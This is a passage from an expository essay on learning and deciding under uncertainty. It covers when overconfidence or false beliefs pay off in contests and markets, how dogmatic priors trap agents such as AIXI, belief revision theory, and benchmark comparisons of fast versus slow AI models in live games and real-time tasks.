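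The ranking also assumes that the agent sees a fixed number of signals before it acts. An agent with little time usually chooses when to stop, and exaggerating the signals then causes many more errors. A robot that counts every report as ten reaches 99.98% confidence after one report. With a 95% threshold, it acts on that report and is wrong 30% of the time, while a correct learner with the same threshold would be wrong 3.3% of the time. The efficiency index also describes what happens after many signals, so it is of little use for judging an agent that will see three or four. With a single signal, the agent that distorts each signal least does best.

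### A case where unwarranted certainty helps

Frick and colleagues find one situation in which a mistaken learner is faster than a correct one. When agents have to learn how reliable their signals are as well as what they point to, an agent that considers several possibilities, including the truth, can learn more slowly than one that is certain of something slightly false.

Suppose two robots have sensors that report "clear" in 70% of clear aisles and 30% of blocked ones. Robot A is unsure whether those figures or 80% and 40% are correct, while robot B is certain that they are 72% and 32%. B is wrong and has no grounds for its certainty, but its index is 0.069, compared with 0.048 for A, so A needs about 45% more reports to become equally accurate. Some mixes of reports are ambiguous to A because they could come from a clear aisle if one pair of figures is right, or from a blocked aisle if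 the other is. A needs more reports even if its prior strongly favours the correct figures, since in the long run the index doesn't depend on that prior.

Unwarranted certainty gives the robot itself a real advantage here, but that advantage depends on luck. If B had been certain of 80% and 40% instead, its index would have been 0.017, far below A's. Frick and colleagues prove that an uncertain agent's index is never lower than that of the worst possibility it considers, so keeping several possibilities open protects against a bad guess. A robot that was certain of the correct figures would have an index of 0.087, higher than both. It is therefore better to test the sensor before the robot needs it, so that the robot gains the speed that comes with certainty without relying on luck.

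### Overconfidence in a contest

Rivals change the problem, because what an agent believes can affect what others get. Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, modelled two individuals who can each claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that one gets it for free. If both do, they fight, each pays a cost c, and the stronger one takes the resource. The expected payoff is

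P(win a fight) × (r − c) − P(lose a fight) × c + P(claim unopposed) × r.

Each individual overestimates or underestimates its rival's strength by a fixed amount. It judges its own strength either correctly or with a constant bias. It claims the resource only if it thinks it is stronger than its rival. More successful strategies spread through the population.

The outcome depends on the ratio of benefit to cost:

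- **Above 3/2:** the only stable population is one in which everybody is overconfident, by exactly the size of the perception error.
- **Between 1/3 and 3/2:** a mix of overconfident and underconfident individuals is stable. An unbiased population can be stable too, but only if the errors are small.
- **Below 1/3:** a population of underconfident individuals is stable.

When errors vary in size along a bell curve, overconfidence prevails once the ratio reaches about 0.7. The threshold falls to about 0.45 if a fight harms the winner only a fifth as much as the loser. In both versions, the bias grows with uncertainty, so the model predicts the most extreme confidence where individuals know least about their rivals.

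Overconfidence helps here because an overconfident individual can get the resource without a fight when a stronger but cautious rival doesn't claim it. It also never avoids a fight it would have won.

To see who benefits, suppose the resource is worth 20 points and a fight costs each side 10. Let the typical difference in strength between two individuals (one standard deviation) equal the perception error. Working through the model's four combinations of errors gives these average payoffs:

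| | Against an unbiased rival | Against an overconfident rival |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased individual | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Overconfident individual | 8.5 | 5.2 |

An individual does better by being overconfident, whatever its rival is like. But if everybody is overconfident, each gets 5.2 points, about a fifth less than the 6.6 they would get if nobody were, because they fight over the same resources in 48% of encounters instead of 17%. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which all players end up worse off when each makes the choice that is best for itself.

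Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, found a similar pattern in a simulation of states at war. Overconfident states prevailed over unbiased and underconfident ones, even though overconfidence makes wars more frequent and more costly.

### Does the winner need a false belief?

Unbiased individuals lose in this model because their rule is to claim a resource only when they think they are stronger, even though a valuable resource is worth claiming against a slightly stronger rival who may back down. In *Evolution*, a commentary on the model, van Veelen and Nowak (2011) point out that the winning behaviour has two possible causes. Individuals may fight only when they seem stronger but overestimate their strength, or they may judge their strength correctly and fight even when a rival seems slightly stronger.

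In the model, adding one unit to an individual's estimate of its own strength is mathematically identical to lowering its threshold for a claim by one unit, so the payoffs in the table would be the same, including the loss to the group. An individual with accurate beliefs has an advantage outside the contest, though, because an overconfident one also carries its error into decisions about whether to train, look for allies or buy insurance.

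Johnson and Fowler suggest that overconfidence may have evolved because it is a shortcut. It leads to the same choices as a demanding calculation of the risks, and it may be faster or easier for natural selection to produce. The simple rule, which compares two strengths and adds a margin, does take less time than the full calculation. But it takes the same time whether the margin is a false belief or part of the threshold. One may have been easier to evolve than the other, which only evidence about animals and people could settle, but the designer of a machine can choose either.

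The same question arises with other biases. *Overestimating Resource Value and Its Effects on Fighting Decisions* describes a simulation of animals competing for food, in which natural selection favoured strategies that overestimated the food's value. The researchers accept that this may be only because overestimating it made the animals more willing to compete.

Van Veelen and Nowak also describe how overconfidence could spread without helping the average person who has it. People who overrate their skill at roulette play more and lose more overall, but the biggest winners are people who have played a lot. If only the top performers survive or get copied, selection will favour overconfidence, and anyone who studies only the successful will conclude that it works.

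### When a mistake works as a commitment

A lower threshold can't always replace a false belief. If rivals can recognise a mistaken agent and adapt to it, the mistake can commit the agent to behaviour that an accurate agent would find hard to keep up. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) illustrates this with two firms that simultaneously choose how much to produce.

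Suppose the profit per unit is 12 minus the two firms' total output. If both firms understand the market, each produces 4 units and earns 16. If one firm instead believes that extra output lowers the price only half as much as it does, it produces 6. Its rival recognises this and does best by cutting back to 3. The mistaken firm then earns 18 and the accurate one 9.

An accurate firm couldn't easily copy this. If its rival produced 3, its own best output would be 4.5, so it would be tempted to cut back from 6. A rival that expected this wouldn't limit itself to 3. The mistaken firm isn't tempted to cut back, because it thinks 6 is the right amount.

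The holder again gains at the expense of others like it. If both firms had the same false belief, each would produce 4.8 units and earn about 11.5 instead of 16. Their customers would gain because the firms would sell more at a lower price.

He and Libgober then ask when a mistaken model can displace the correct one, meaning that a small group of agents who hold it earns more than the accurate majority. An agent may face different games, and a commitment that helps in one can hurt in another. With one fixed false belief, the agent responds to its rivals the same way in every game, but a model with several false versions lets it learn from its results which version fits best and so choose a different commitment in each game.

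Their main theorem has two parts. The leader's payoff is what an agent gets if it can commit to an action and its rival then makes the best reply.

- **Some mistaken model that learns can displace the correct one** if accurate agents get less than the leader's payoff in at least one game, and if the results let agents tell the games apart.
- **No single fixed belief can displace it**, for at least one mix of games, if no fixed belief, and no weighted average of several, matches the accurate agents' payoff in every game.

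If both conditions hold, there is a mix of games in which only a mistaken model that learns from data can displace the correct one. He and Libgober give an example with three actions and two equally likely games:

| Agent facing the accurate majority | Game A | Game B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Mistaken, learns from its results | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Fixed belief, answers action 3 with action 1 | at most 0.10 | at most 0.55 | at most 0.325 |
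| Fixed belief, answers action 3 with action 2 | at most 0.30 | at most 0.14 | at most 0.22 |
| Fixed belief, answers action 3 with action 3 | at most 0.20 | at most 0.40 | at most 0.30 |

The mistake that succeeds is an illusion of control, in which the agent believes that its results depend only on its own action. It has one version of this belief for each game and uses its results to choose between them. In game B, it becomes convinced that action 1 is best whatever its rival does. The rival adapts, and both earn 0.50.

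The winning agent is dogmatic only in believing that its rival's action doesn't matter, and it responds to evidence about everything else, so its success doesn't amount to a defence of dogmatic priors in general. An earlier version of the paper, *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications*, gives an example where an error helps or hurts depending on whether the agent learns. Firms that overestimate how similar their rivals' information is to their own earn more than accurate firms if they estimate from market results how strongly prices respond to supply. If they start with the correct figure, the error makes them earn less.

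A shared mistake can help the whole group. In another of He and Libgober's examples, two players each choose a low or high investment. With suitable numbers, both earn 2 if both invest little and 2.5 if both invest a lot, but each is always better off investing little, so accurate players earn 2 when they meet. Players who overestimate how much their investments reinforce each other invest a lot when they meet, and earn 2.5. They do badly as a small minority because they also invest a lot against accurate players, who invest little and earn 3 while they earn 0.5. Once they are the majority, the results they see lead them to invest little against accurate players, and they earn more than accurate players do.

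These advantages disappear if nobody reacts to the agent's beliefs. When an agent's payoff doesn't depend on what others do, no mistaken model can displace the correct one, whether or not it learns. This applies to the robot deciding whether an aisle is clear, because its confidence doesn't affect whether a pallet is in the way. The advantage can also disappear in a contest if rivals can't tell which kind of agent they face. He and Libgober show that in a single game where agents know how others play, a mistaken group that nobody can recognise never earns more than the accurate one.

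Even when commitment is valuable, it doesn't require a false belief. The accurate firm could sign a contract to deliver 6 units, or let a program that its rival can inspect set its output. Either would make the rival retreat while the firm still believed the truth about the market. The false belief is useful mainly to agents that can't bind themselves in these ways, and it gets them a better response from their rivals but doesn't save them time.

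## Can experience correct a prior that was wrong?

An agent that is wrong about how often something happens can usually correct itself by observing more cases. How long this takes depends on the strength of its prior. Suppose the warehouse robot expects 90% of aisles to be clear, but only half are. By the updating formula, its average error after n aisles is

0.4 × m / (m + n),

where m is the number of observations the prior is worth. To bring its estimate down to 0.6, the robot has to cut the error to a quarter, which takes three times as many new observations as the prior is worth. That means about 30 aisles if the prior is worth 10 observations and about 300 if it is worth 100. If the prior is infinitely strong, it never happens.

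The robot's decisions improve well before its estimate is accurate. Take the robot with the 70% sensor, which drives on once it is 95% sure that the aisle is clear, and suppose an operator tells it afterwards whether each aisle was blocked:

| Robot's estimate of the share of clear aisles | Net "clear" reports it needs | Share of blocked aisles it enters | Aisles to get there if the prior is worth 10 | If it is worth 100 | If it is worth 10,000 |
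|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 43% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Below 0.89 | 2 | 18% | 1 | 3 | 240 |
| Below 0.78 | 3 | 8% | 5 | 45 | 4,400 |
| Below 0.60 | 4 | 3% | 30 | 300 | 30,000 |

Once its estimate falls below 0.6, the robot behaves exactly like one with an accurate prior. At 20 aisles an hour, it reaches that point in an hour and a half with the weakest of these priors, in 15 hours with the middle one, and in about two months of nonstop work with the strongest. Because it has only a few seconds at each corner, it can correct the prior only over many decisions, and it makes extra mistakes in the meantime.

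### When actions decide what the agent sees

Without the operator, the robot finds out whether an aisle is blocked only by driving into it. A robot that is too optimistic about the aisles will do that often, so it will correct its estimate. But suppose a robot has no time for sensor reports and wrongly believes that 90% of aisles are blocked. It turns back every time without finding out whether the aisle is blocked, so its estimate will be the same after 10,000 aisles, even if its prior has the weight of only ten observations.

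In *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba (2021) finds the same asymmetry among investors. Extreme pessimists about the stock market stay out of it, so nothing contradicts them, while extreme optimists trade and gradually learn what the market is like.

### The dogmatic prior of an ideal agent

This problem affects even an agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. It gives every computable environment a prior weight, with more weight on simpler ones. It updates these weights as it observes, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal only on average, under its own prior, so another agent can earn more reward in some environments.

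That qualification turns out to matter a great deal. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a prior that can make AIXI follow almost any policy, however bad. The construction has three steps:

1. Choose any policy that a computer could follow.
2. Imagine an environment that looks perfectly normal while the agent follows the policy, but pays no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. (Leike and Hutter call this going to hell.)
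3. Give this environment a share 1/(1 + ε) of the prior, where ε is a small number, and leave the remaining ε/(1 + ε) to AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments.

While AIXI follows the policy, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so no observation changes the odds between them. With ε at 0.1, AIXI initially assigns a 91% probability to being punished for departing from the policy, and it still assigns 91% after following the policy for a billion steps.

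AIXI also has no reason to test this belief. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and only the ordinary mixture gives any reward after AIXI departs from the policy, so AIXI expects at most 0.1/1.1, or 0.091, from departing. It will therefore stick to the policy as long as it expects an average reward above 0.1 from it, even if another policy would earn nearly 1. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a point for each binary digit it predicts correctly. If it is dogmatic about a policy that gets only every third digit right, it will do worse than random guessing.

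A confidence of 91% isn't extreme, since it is odds of 10 to 1 and a single reading from the robot's first sensor was enough to shift odds by that much. A single departure that earned any reward would rule out the punishing environment. The prior is dogmatic because AIXI never chooses the action that would produce this evidence, so leaving some probability on the alternative doesn't help by itself.

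A wrong prior is much less harmful to a system that only predicts than to one that acts. If the prior gives the ordinary mixture a 9% share, the predictor's extra loss totals at most about 3.5 bits, however long the sequence. An agent that acts with the same prior can lose most of the reward it could ever have earned.

Leike and Hutter's theorem shows that an agent can be a perfect Bayesian and still be trapped by its prior. It doesn't show that a sensible prior would trap an agent, because they built this one to be bad and call the programming language behind it unnatural. The trap can't work if the agent considers only environments where it can see the full state and always get back to any earlier one, and if it plans further and further ahead. Such an agent will eventually do as well as possible.

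Exploration also helps. In one method, Thompson sampling, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent that gives the ordinary mixture 9% would pick it about once in 11 draws, depart from the policy and discover that nothing bad happens. But if the punishment were real, departing from the policy would ruin the agent. Leike and Hutter point out that one exploring version of AIXI has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet its formal standard of success by entering a trap, because every policy is optimal once the agent's actions no longer make any difference.

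*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) suggests the problem may be worse for agents that model themselves as part of the world, because such an agent can take its own departure from a policy as evidence that it lives in a world with low rewards. The paper describes it as an open problem how to explore safely while still overcoming dogmatic beliefs.

### When learning makes things worse

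A false certainty about one thing can also distort what an agent learns about another. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study a person who overrates their own ability while trying to learn about something else that affects their results, such as a teammate's ability. They use "overconfident" to mean overrating oneself, which is narrower than being too certain in general. The person never revises the belief about their own ability, so they blame every disappointing result on the other factor.

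Suppose a firm's sales are a baseline plus a return on each unit of advertising, and its profit is sales minus half the square of its advertising budget. The best budget then equals the return. The true baseline is 50 and the true return is 10, so the best possible profit is 100. One firm is certain that its baseline is 74, and another is certain that it is 26. Both begin with the right budget and re-estimate the return after each round. Leaving out random noise, this is what happens:

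| | Firm that overrates its baseline | Firm that underrates its baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Budget in round 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Round 2 | 7.6 | 12.4 |
| Round 3 | 6.8 | 11.9 |
| Round 4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Eventually | 6 | 12 |
| Profit lost per round | 8 | 2 |

The first firm expects sales of 174 and gets 150, so it concludes that advertising works less well than it thought and cuts its budget. The cut lowers sales, which again fall short of its expectation, so it cuts further. Its profit falls as it learns more. The second firm's sales at first exceed its expectation, so it spends too much. Its sales then fall short of its new expectation, and it partly reverses the mistake. *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?* (2020) describes the first pattern as self-defeating and the second as self-correcting. Both firms misjudge the baseline by 24, but the error costs the first firm four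 times as much.

Neither firm will notice anything wrong once its belief and budget stop changing. With a budget of 6, the first firm predicts sales of 74 + 6 × 6 = 110, and its actual sales are 50 + 10 × 6 = 110. Economists call this stable point a Berk–Nash equilibrium, which Esponda and Pouzo (2016) define by two conditions in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*. The agent's action must be the best one given its belief, and its belief must fit the results of that action at least as well as any other belief it considers possible.

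The best fit can still be a poor one. Esponda and Pouzo describe an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones, without realising that an unusually good or bad performance tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. If performances are independent and follow a standard bell curve, students do on average 0.8 points worse after praise and 0.8 points better after criticism. The instructor concludes that praise harms performance and criticism improves it, and becomes more certain of this after watching more students.

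People in experiments seem to learn this way. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports that letting biased people experiment and gather new information was ineffective and sometimes made their beliefs worse. But it is less clear that this feedback explains most lasting errors. Galindo (2023), in *Learning with Misspecified Models*, compared wrong initial beliefs, learning traps and biased updating in a laboratory experiment, and found that biased updating was the main cause.

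### Would the agent switch to a better model?

A sensible firm might consider that its baseline could be wrong, as Ba's agents do. Each agent uses its current model to interpret results and choose actions, but also tracks how well a rival model would have predicted the same results. It switches to the rival when the evidence favours that model by more than a set factor, which we can take to be 20.

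This doesn't help the firm that overrates its baseline. At a budget of 6, its model and the correct one both predict sales of 110, so new results favour neither, and the factor of 20 may never be reached. Ba proves that a wrong model can survive against every possible rival, including the truth, if and only if two conditions hold. First, there must be a resting point at which the model predicts results perfectly, and an agent that used only this model must have some chance of settling there for good. Second, the agent's prior must be concentrated near that point from the start. With a more spread-out prior, there is always some rival that would displace the model.

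Ba also finds that overconfidence is more likely to survive than underconfidence, and traces the difference to the feedback described above. For example, suppose the two firms can choose only budgets of 6, 10 or 14. The firm that overrates its baseline still ends up at 6, where its predictions are perfect. The other firm has no budget it can settle on. At 10 it estimates the return at 12.4 and moves to 14, and at 14 it estimates 11.7 and moves back to 10. With results from both budgets, its estimate stays near 12, and its predictions are off by 4 every time. If the noise in sales has a standard deviation of 1, a typical round favours the correct model by about 3,000 to 1, so the firm soon switches to it.

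A low threshold for switching is also risky. If an agent starts with the correct model, the chance that a particular wrong rival will ever lead by a factor of 20 is at most one in 20. With 20 rivals, that limit no longer protects the agent, because one of them may well fit the noise. Ba shows that an agent comparing several rival models needs a threshold that is high relative to their number. In *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba adds that a simple wrong model with an entrenched prior can be more robust than a complex correct one.

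### Getting stuck without a false certainty

In these examples, the agent's current model rules out the truth. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) shows that agents can get stuck on a false belief even if they rule out nothing. The advertiser in the paper is uncertain about both the baseline and the return, has the right model of how sales depend on them, and updates by Bayes' rule.

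The advertiser can separate the baseline from the return only by trying different budgets. If it always spends the same amount, a high baseline with a low return looks just like the reverse. Its information about the return is its initial information plus

sum of (budget − average budget)², over all rounds.

The advertiser will find the true return only if this sum grows without limit. But it sets each budget to match its current estimate, so the budget changes only when the estimate does. The advertiser learns little about the return from a budget close to the past average, so its estimate barely moves, and it sets the next budget close to the average too. Kaji and colleagues prove that these budget changes shrink so fast that the sum stays finite.

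Over many rounds, the gap between the budget and its past average almost certainly shrinks toward zero, even though each round multiplies it by a random factor that averages about 1. For example, if the factor is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5, one round of each leaves only 75% of the gap, because 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Kaji and colleagues simulated 2,000 advertisers for 5,000 rounds. The true baseline and the true return on advertising were both 10, and all the advertisers started with the same weak prior, centred on those values. They differed only in the random noise in their sales. By the end, their estimates had essentially stopped changing; 56% overestimated their baseline and underestimated the return, and 44% did the opposite.

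Kaji and colleagues call the first group overconfident because its members overrate themselves. These advertisers aren't more certain than they should be, though. Each has limited information about the return and so remains unsure of it, and a Bayesian agent with a sound prior makes errors of about the size it expects. The theorem also shows only that almost every advertiser will have a final error, not how large it will be.

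In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026), the same economists show that even a forward-looking firm won't experiment enough if it values future profit slightly less than present profit. Once the firm is fairly sure of its estimate, the benefit of another test is too small for it to keep varying its budget. In one simulation, the true return was 1, and the firms started with an estimate of 0.5 and a prior worth five observations. After 1,000 rounds, the median estimate had risen only to 0.53. If each round had been informative about the return, the prior would have carried only 0.5% of the weight by then.

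This isn't a mistake by the firm. Kaji and colleagues prove that any policy with a real chance of finding the truth earns less, by the firm's own estimate, than the best policy without one. Only an infinitely patient firm can learn the truth without giving up profit, because it cares only about its long-run average profit. An agent in a hurry is at the other extreme and has even less reason to run tests.

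The result applies to a stable, linear world in which the agent learns only from its own actions. Data from other firms, or an experiment the firm has to run, could change it. The firm can separate the baseline from the return by trying two different budgets, if it repeats both often enough.

However, varying actions can backfire for an agent that misjudges how long they take to have an effect. *Misspecified Beliefs about Time Lags* (2020) studies such an agent, which credits each result to the wrong action. This does no harm while the agent keeps repeating one action, because the action it credits is then the same as the one that caused the result. If it switches often, the false lessons can outweigh the correct ones. In one example, the result depends on the previous action, but the agent attributes it to the current one. It can end up choosing the worse action almost half the time, indefinitely.

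### When a certainty proves false

When an agent observes something it had ruled out, Bayes' rule gives no answer, because it would have to divide by a probability of 0. Ba mentions a proposal by the economist Pietro Ortoleva, under which the agent then switches to a different prior. Philosophers and computer scientists have a separate theory for this case, which uses no probabilities.

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of belief revision in 1985, and it is known by their initials, AGM. Suppose a robot believes that it is night and that the loading-bay door is always locked at night, so it also believes that the door is locked. Then it finds the door open. It has to give up either its belief that it is night or its belief that the door is always locked at night, and logic alone doesn't determine which.

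AGM requires the agent to change its beliefs as little as possible. The main rules are:

- The agent accepts the new fact.
- If the new fact is compatible with its beliefs, it adds the fact and gives up nothing.
- Its beliefs remain consistent, unless the new fact contradicts itself.
- The wording of the fact makes no difference.

An agent that follows these rules, and two more about facts that have several parts, behaves as if it had ranked all possible states of the world by plausibility. When it learns a fact, it adopts the most plausible state in which the fact is true. If the robot considers an open door in daytime more plausible than an open door at night, it concludes that its clock is wrong. The ranking plays much of the role of a prior, and AGM includes no method for choosing it.

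The first rule makes the theory unsuitable for unreliable evidence. A robot that accepted every report from its 70% sensor as fact would change its belief whenever two reports disagreed. Bayes' rule handles such reports better because it weighs them.

### Repeated revision

AGM covers what an agent should believe after one surprise, but not how it should then rank the possibilities, and it needs that ranking to handle the next surprise. In 1997, Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed extra rules. States that agree with the new fact should keep their order relative to one another, and so should states that conflict with it. These rules leave open how to combine the two groups into one ranking.

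Two methods that follow these rules can give very different results. After finding the door open, the robot could move only the best matching state to the top, or it could move every state with an open door above every state with a locked one:

| State | Original rank | Only the best match moves up | All matches move up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night, door locked | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Day, door open | 2 | 1 | 1 |
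| Day, door locked | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Night, door open | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Now an operator tells the robot that it is night. Under the first method, the door is locked in the highest-ranked night state, so the robot stops believing in the open door it has just seen. Under the second, it believes that it is night and the door is open. The second method looks better here, but it puts the latest news above everything the agent knew before, which is dangerous if the news is wrong.

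The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn avoided this choice by giving each state a numerical rank and each new fact a strength. These numbers add up much as log-odds do, so the agent can handle any series of surprises. But it has to store and update how firmly it holds each belief, so it again needs much of the bookkeeping that Bayes' rule requires.

### How long does revision take?

A minimal change to an agent's beliefs can be slow to compute. As with belief networks, there are usually far too many possible states for the agent to store a full ranking of them. It can instead store a list of beliefs and look for the smallest set to give up. If a new fact creates 20 separate conflicts, and the agent can resolve each by dropping either of two beliefs, there are 2^20, or about a million, minimal ways to revise.

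In 1992, Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob analysed how hard it is to tell whether a statement still follows from a set of beliefs after a revision. For most of the methods they examined, the worst case appears to be harder than the NP-hard problem of checking whether a list of beliefs is consistent. There is no known fast way to find the answer, even with a computer that could do every such check instantly.

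A designer can avoid most of this work by ranking the beliefs in advance from the firmest to the most expendable. When the robot learns a fact that contradicts them, it goes down the list and keeps each belief that is consistent with the new fact and the beliefs it has already kept. A list of 100 beliefs takes at most 100 consistency checks, which are quick if the beliefs are simple if-then rules. But the ranking is the designer's guess. If it ranks the clock's reading above the rule about the door, and the clock has stopped, the robot will keep the wrong time and give up a correct rule.

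## In which environments does a fast answer beat a better one?

An agent can act at once on a stored rule or trained response, but it could usually find a better answer with more time. Whether it should take that time depends on five features of its environment: how fast the right answer changes, how much harm a mistake does, whether the mistake can be undone, how stable the base rates are, and how soon feedback arrives.

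The first factor is how quickly the environment changes. Suppose again that an aisle has a 10% chance each second of switching between blocked and clear. If a method is right 80% of the time and answers in half a second, its answer is still right about 77% of the time when the robot acts on it. A method that never makes a mistake has to answer within about 2.8 seconds to do as well. If it takes 19 seconds, its answer is still right only 51% of the time.

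The other four features determine how much a wrong answer matters and how likely the fast answer is to be wrong. A robot that enters a blocked aisle loses a few seconds if it can back out, but a robot that hits a person does permanent harm. A trained response is accurate where the base rates match those in its training data, and feedback shows when they no longer match.

### Games that keep running

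*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of delay directly by having AI models play games on a paused clock and a live clock. Its benchmark, RealtimeBench, has 180 tasks in six types of game. Three are versions of Mario, Snake and Tetris. In the others, the player dodges obstacles (Temple), steers and shoots (River), or flaps through gaps between pipes (Bird). The model receives a text description of the game and picks from the legal actions. The game stops until the model answers on the paused clock, but continues on the live clock, where the previous action stays in effect until a new one arrives. The score is the player's progress as a percentage of a fixed target.

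The researchers compared two models on both clocks. GPT-6.1-sol, a large language model from OpenAI, reasons before it answers and took about 19 seconds per response. Jev, from TypeSafe AI, assigns a probability to each listed option in a single pass, much like the amortised networks described earlier. It writes no text and took about half a second per response.

| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | Jev, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, live | Jev, live |
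|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.2 | 29.3 | 6.2 | 21.8 |
| Snake | 42.7 | 39.7 | 0.1 | 15.0 |
| Tetris | 57.1 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 17.7 |
| Temple | 43.9 | 25.7 | 0.6 | 10.9 |
| River | 38.0 | 41.6 | 0.1 | 8.6 |
| Bird | 33.2 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| Average | 43.9 | 28.3 | 1.51 | 13.51 |

GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six paused games, but Jev did better in all six live ones. In Tetris, GPT-6.1-sol typically took 31 seconds to respond, long enough that a piece could fall about 70 rows even at the slowest setting. GPT-6.1-sol's live scores in Snake, Tetris, Temple and Bird each equal the score of at least one of the weakest fast models, so they are probably close to what a player gets with no useful control.

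Speed alone was not enough, though. Jev lost more than half of its paused score on the live clock, and its average fell to 6.6 when the games ran twice as fast. None of the 13 models that Pan and colleagues tested averaged above 16.62 without the kind of teaching between attempts that a later section describes. Once a model is quick enough to keep up with the game, the quality of its decisions matters again. Ten of the 13 answered in under a second on average, but their scores ranged from 1.65 to 16.62. The fastest of them, at 0.25 seconds, scored 7.4, while the two best took 0.65 and 0.82 seconds, both slower than Jev.

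### Right when chosen, wrong when applied

In one recorded game of Snake, the model chose to turn left, which was safe on the board it saw. But the model took 824 milliseconds to respond, and the snake moves every 667 milliseconds, so the snake moved down a square before the turn took effect. The turn then led it into a fatal decoy. Analyzing the observed board more carefully would not have helped, because the chosen move was already safe on that board.

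The relevant delay is the age of the action, which Pan and colleagues define as the time from the observation until the action takes effect. This can be longer than the latency, since a finished answer may have to wait for the game's next step. If an agent's usual delay is known, the agent can allow for it by choosing an action for the state predicted when the action will take effect.

This works best when the near future is predictable. In *Accelerating Multi-modal LLM Gaming Performance via Input Prediction and Mishit Correction*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried it with a simulated walking figure. Their controller plans several moves ahead and carries them out, replanning only if the figure's state differs too much from the predicted one. A small network corrects minor differences. The method cut planning calls from 500 to 282 and reduced the total reward by 7.1%. Something similar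 may explain why Bird was the only game in which Jev did as well live as paused. Each answer in Bird is a schedule of flaps, which the game follows while the model works on the next answer.

### How fast does the world have to change?

*StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) simulates four kinds of live work outside games: debugging software, guiding an assembly station, handling a support call and controlling a presentation by voice. In each, an application uses the model's latest answer until a newer one arrives, and the score is the share of time that the answer in use is right. A late answer could, for example, leave a call recorder running while a customer reads out card details.

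Suppose the right answer changes K times in T seconds, and a model needs L seconds to respond. An outdated answer is then in force for about K × L seconds. If the model is right about a fraction U of the situations it sees,

share of time right ≈ U × (1 − K × L / T).

This holds as long as L is shorter than the gaps between changes. Take a slow model that is right 95% of the time and needs three seconds, and a fast one that is right 70% of the time and needs 0.3 seconds:

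| The right answer changes every | Slow model is right | Fast model is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 90% of the time | 70% |
| 10.6 seconds | 68% | 68% |
| 5 seconds | 38% | 66% |

The fast model is therefore better if the right answer changes more often than about once every 11 seconds. In Lin and Wang's simulations, it changed about every five seconds at the standard pace. They also worked out what the same responses would have scored at other paces, from four times as fast to four times as slow, and averaged the results. Luna, Terra and Astra are three OpenAI models:

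| Model | Right, ignoring time | Average share of time right |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, low reasoning | 99.9% | 49.5% |
| Terra, low reasoning | 95.8% | 52.1% |
| Terra, no reasoning | 81.9% | 55.5% |
| Luna, low reasoning | 89.9% | 45.5% |
| Luna, no reasoning | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Jev | 62.4% | 58.5% |

Astra almost never misjudged a situation, but it had the right answer in place only half the time. Jev misjudged more than a third of the situations and still did better, because it responded in 0.23 seconds and lost only about four points to delay.

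These results also bear on the objection that Pan and colleagues ran GPT-6.1-sol only at medium reasoning effort in the RealtimeBench comparison, when it would have answered sooner with less. Turning reasoning off helped Terra, which kept most of its accuracy, but hurt Luna, whose accuracy fell by half. So the value of a quick answer depends on how well the model performs without reasoning, which a designer has to measure for each model.

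Whether a fast answer beats a better one also depends on the task. In debugging, Jev was right 38.8% of the time and Terra with low reasoning 51.9%, although Lin and Wang varied the pace over the same range as in the other three kinds of work. The best system they tested, a fast model whose answers a slower one corrected, was right only about two thirds of the time.

### When rivals are fast too

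A delay can also be harmful because it lets a rival act first. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested language models in a trading simulation and in the fighting game Street Fighter. The trading simulation used second-by-second historical prices. Agents could profit when the gap between buying and selling prices was wide enough, and those that responded soonest got the best prices.

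The researchers varied both the size of the models and the precision of their calculations. Doing more of the arithmetic with 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers makes a model faster but less accurate. In both settings, results improved as the models got faster until a certain point, then declined as their decisions got worse.

The best balance between speed and accuracy differed in the two settings. In Street Fighter, models that responded 20% faster consistently beat slower ones. The game's strategy is fairly simple, so a small model with a few worked examples can choose adequate moves. Trading required more accuracy, because small models often misread the price patterns and a bad trade loses money. Tuning the balance to each setting raised the win rate in Street Fighter by up to 80% and the daily trading yield by up to 26.52%.

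Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Scaling* that time pressure can overturn a ranking of models. In their war game, two models command identical armies and can see only part of the map. One version is turn-based with no time limit, and the other runs in real time, so the battle continues while the models think. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which reasons at length, won every turn-based match and ranked first of 14 models. In real time, it won 21% of its matches and ranked 17th of 18. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, rose from 11th to second.

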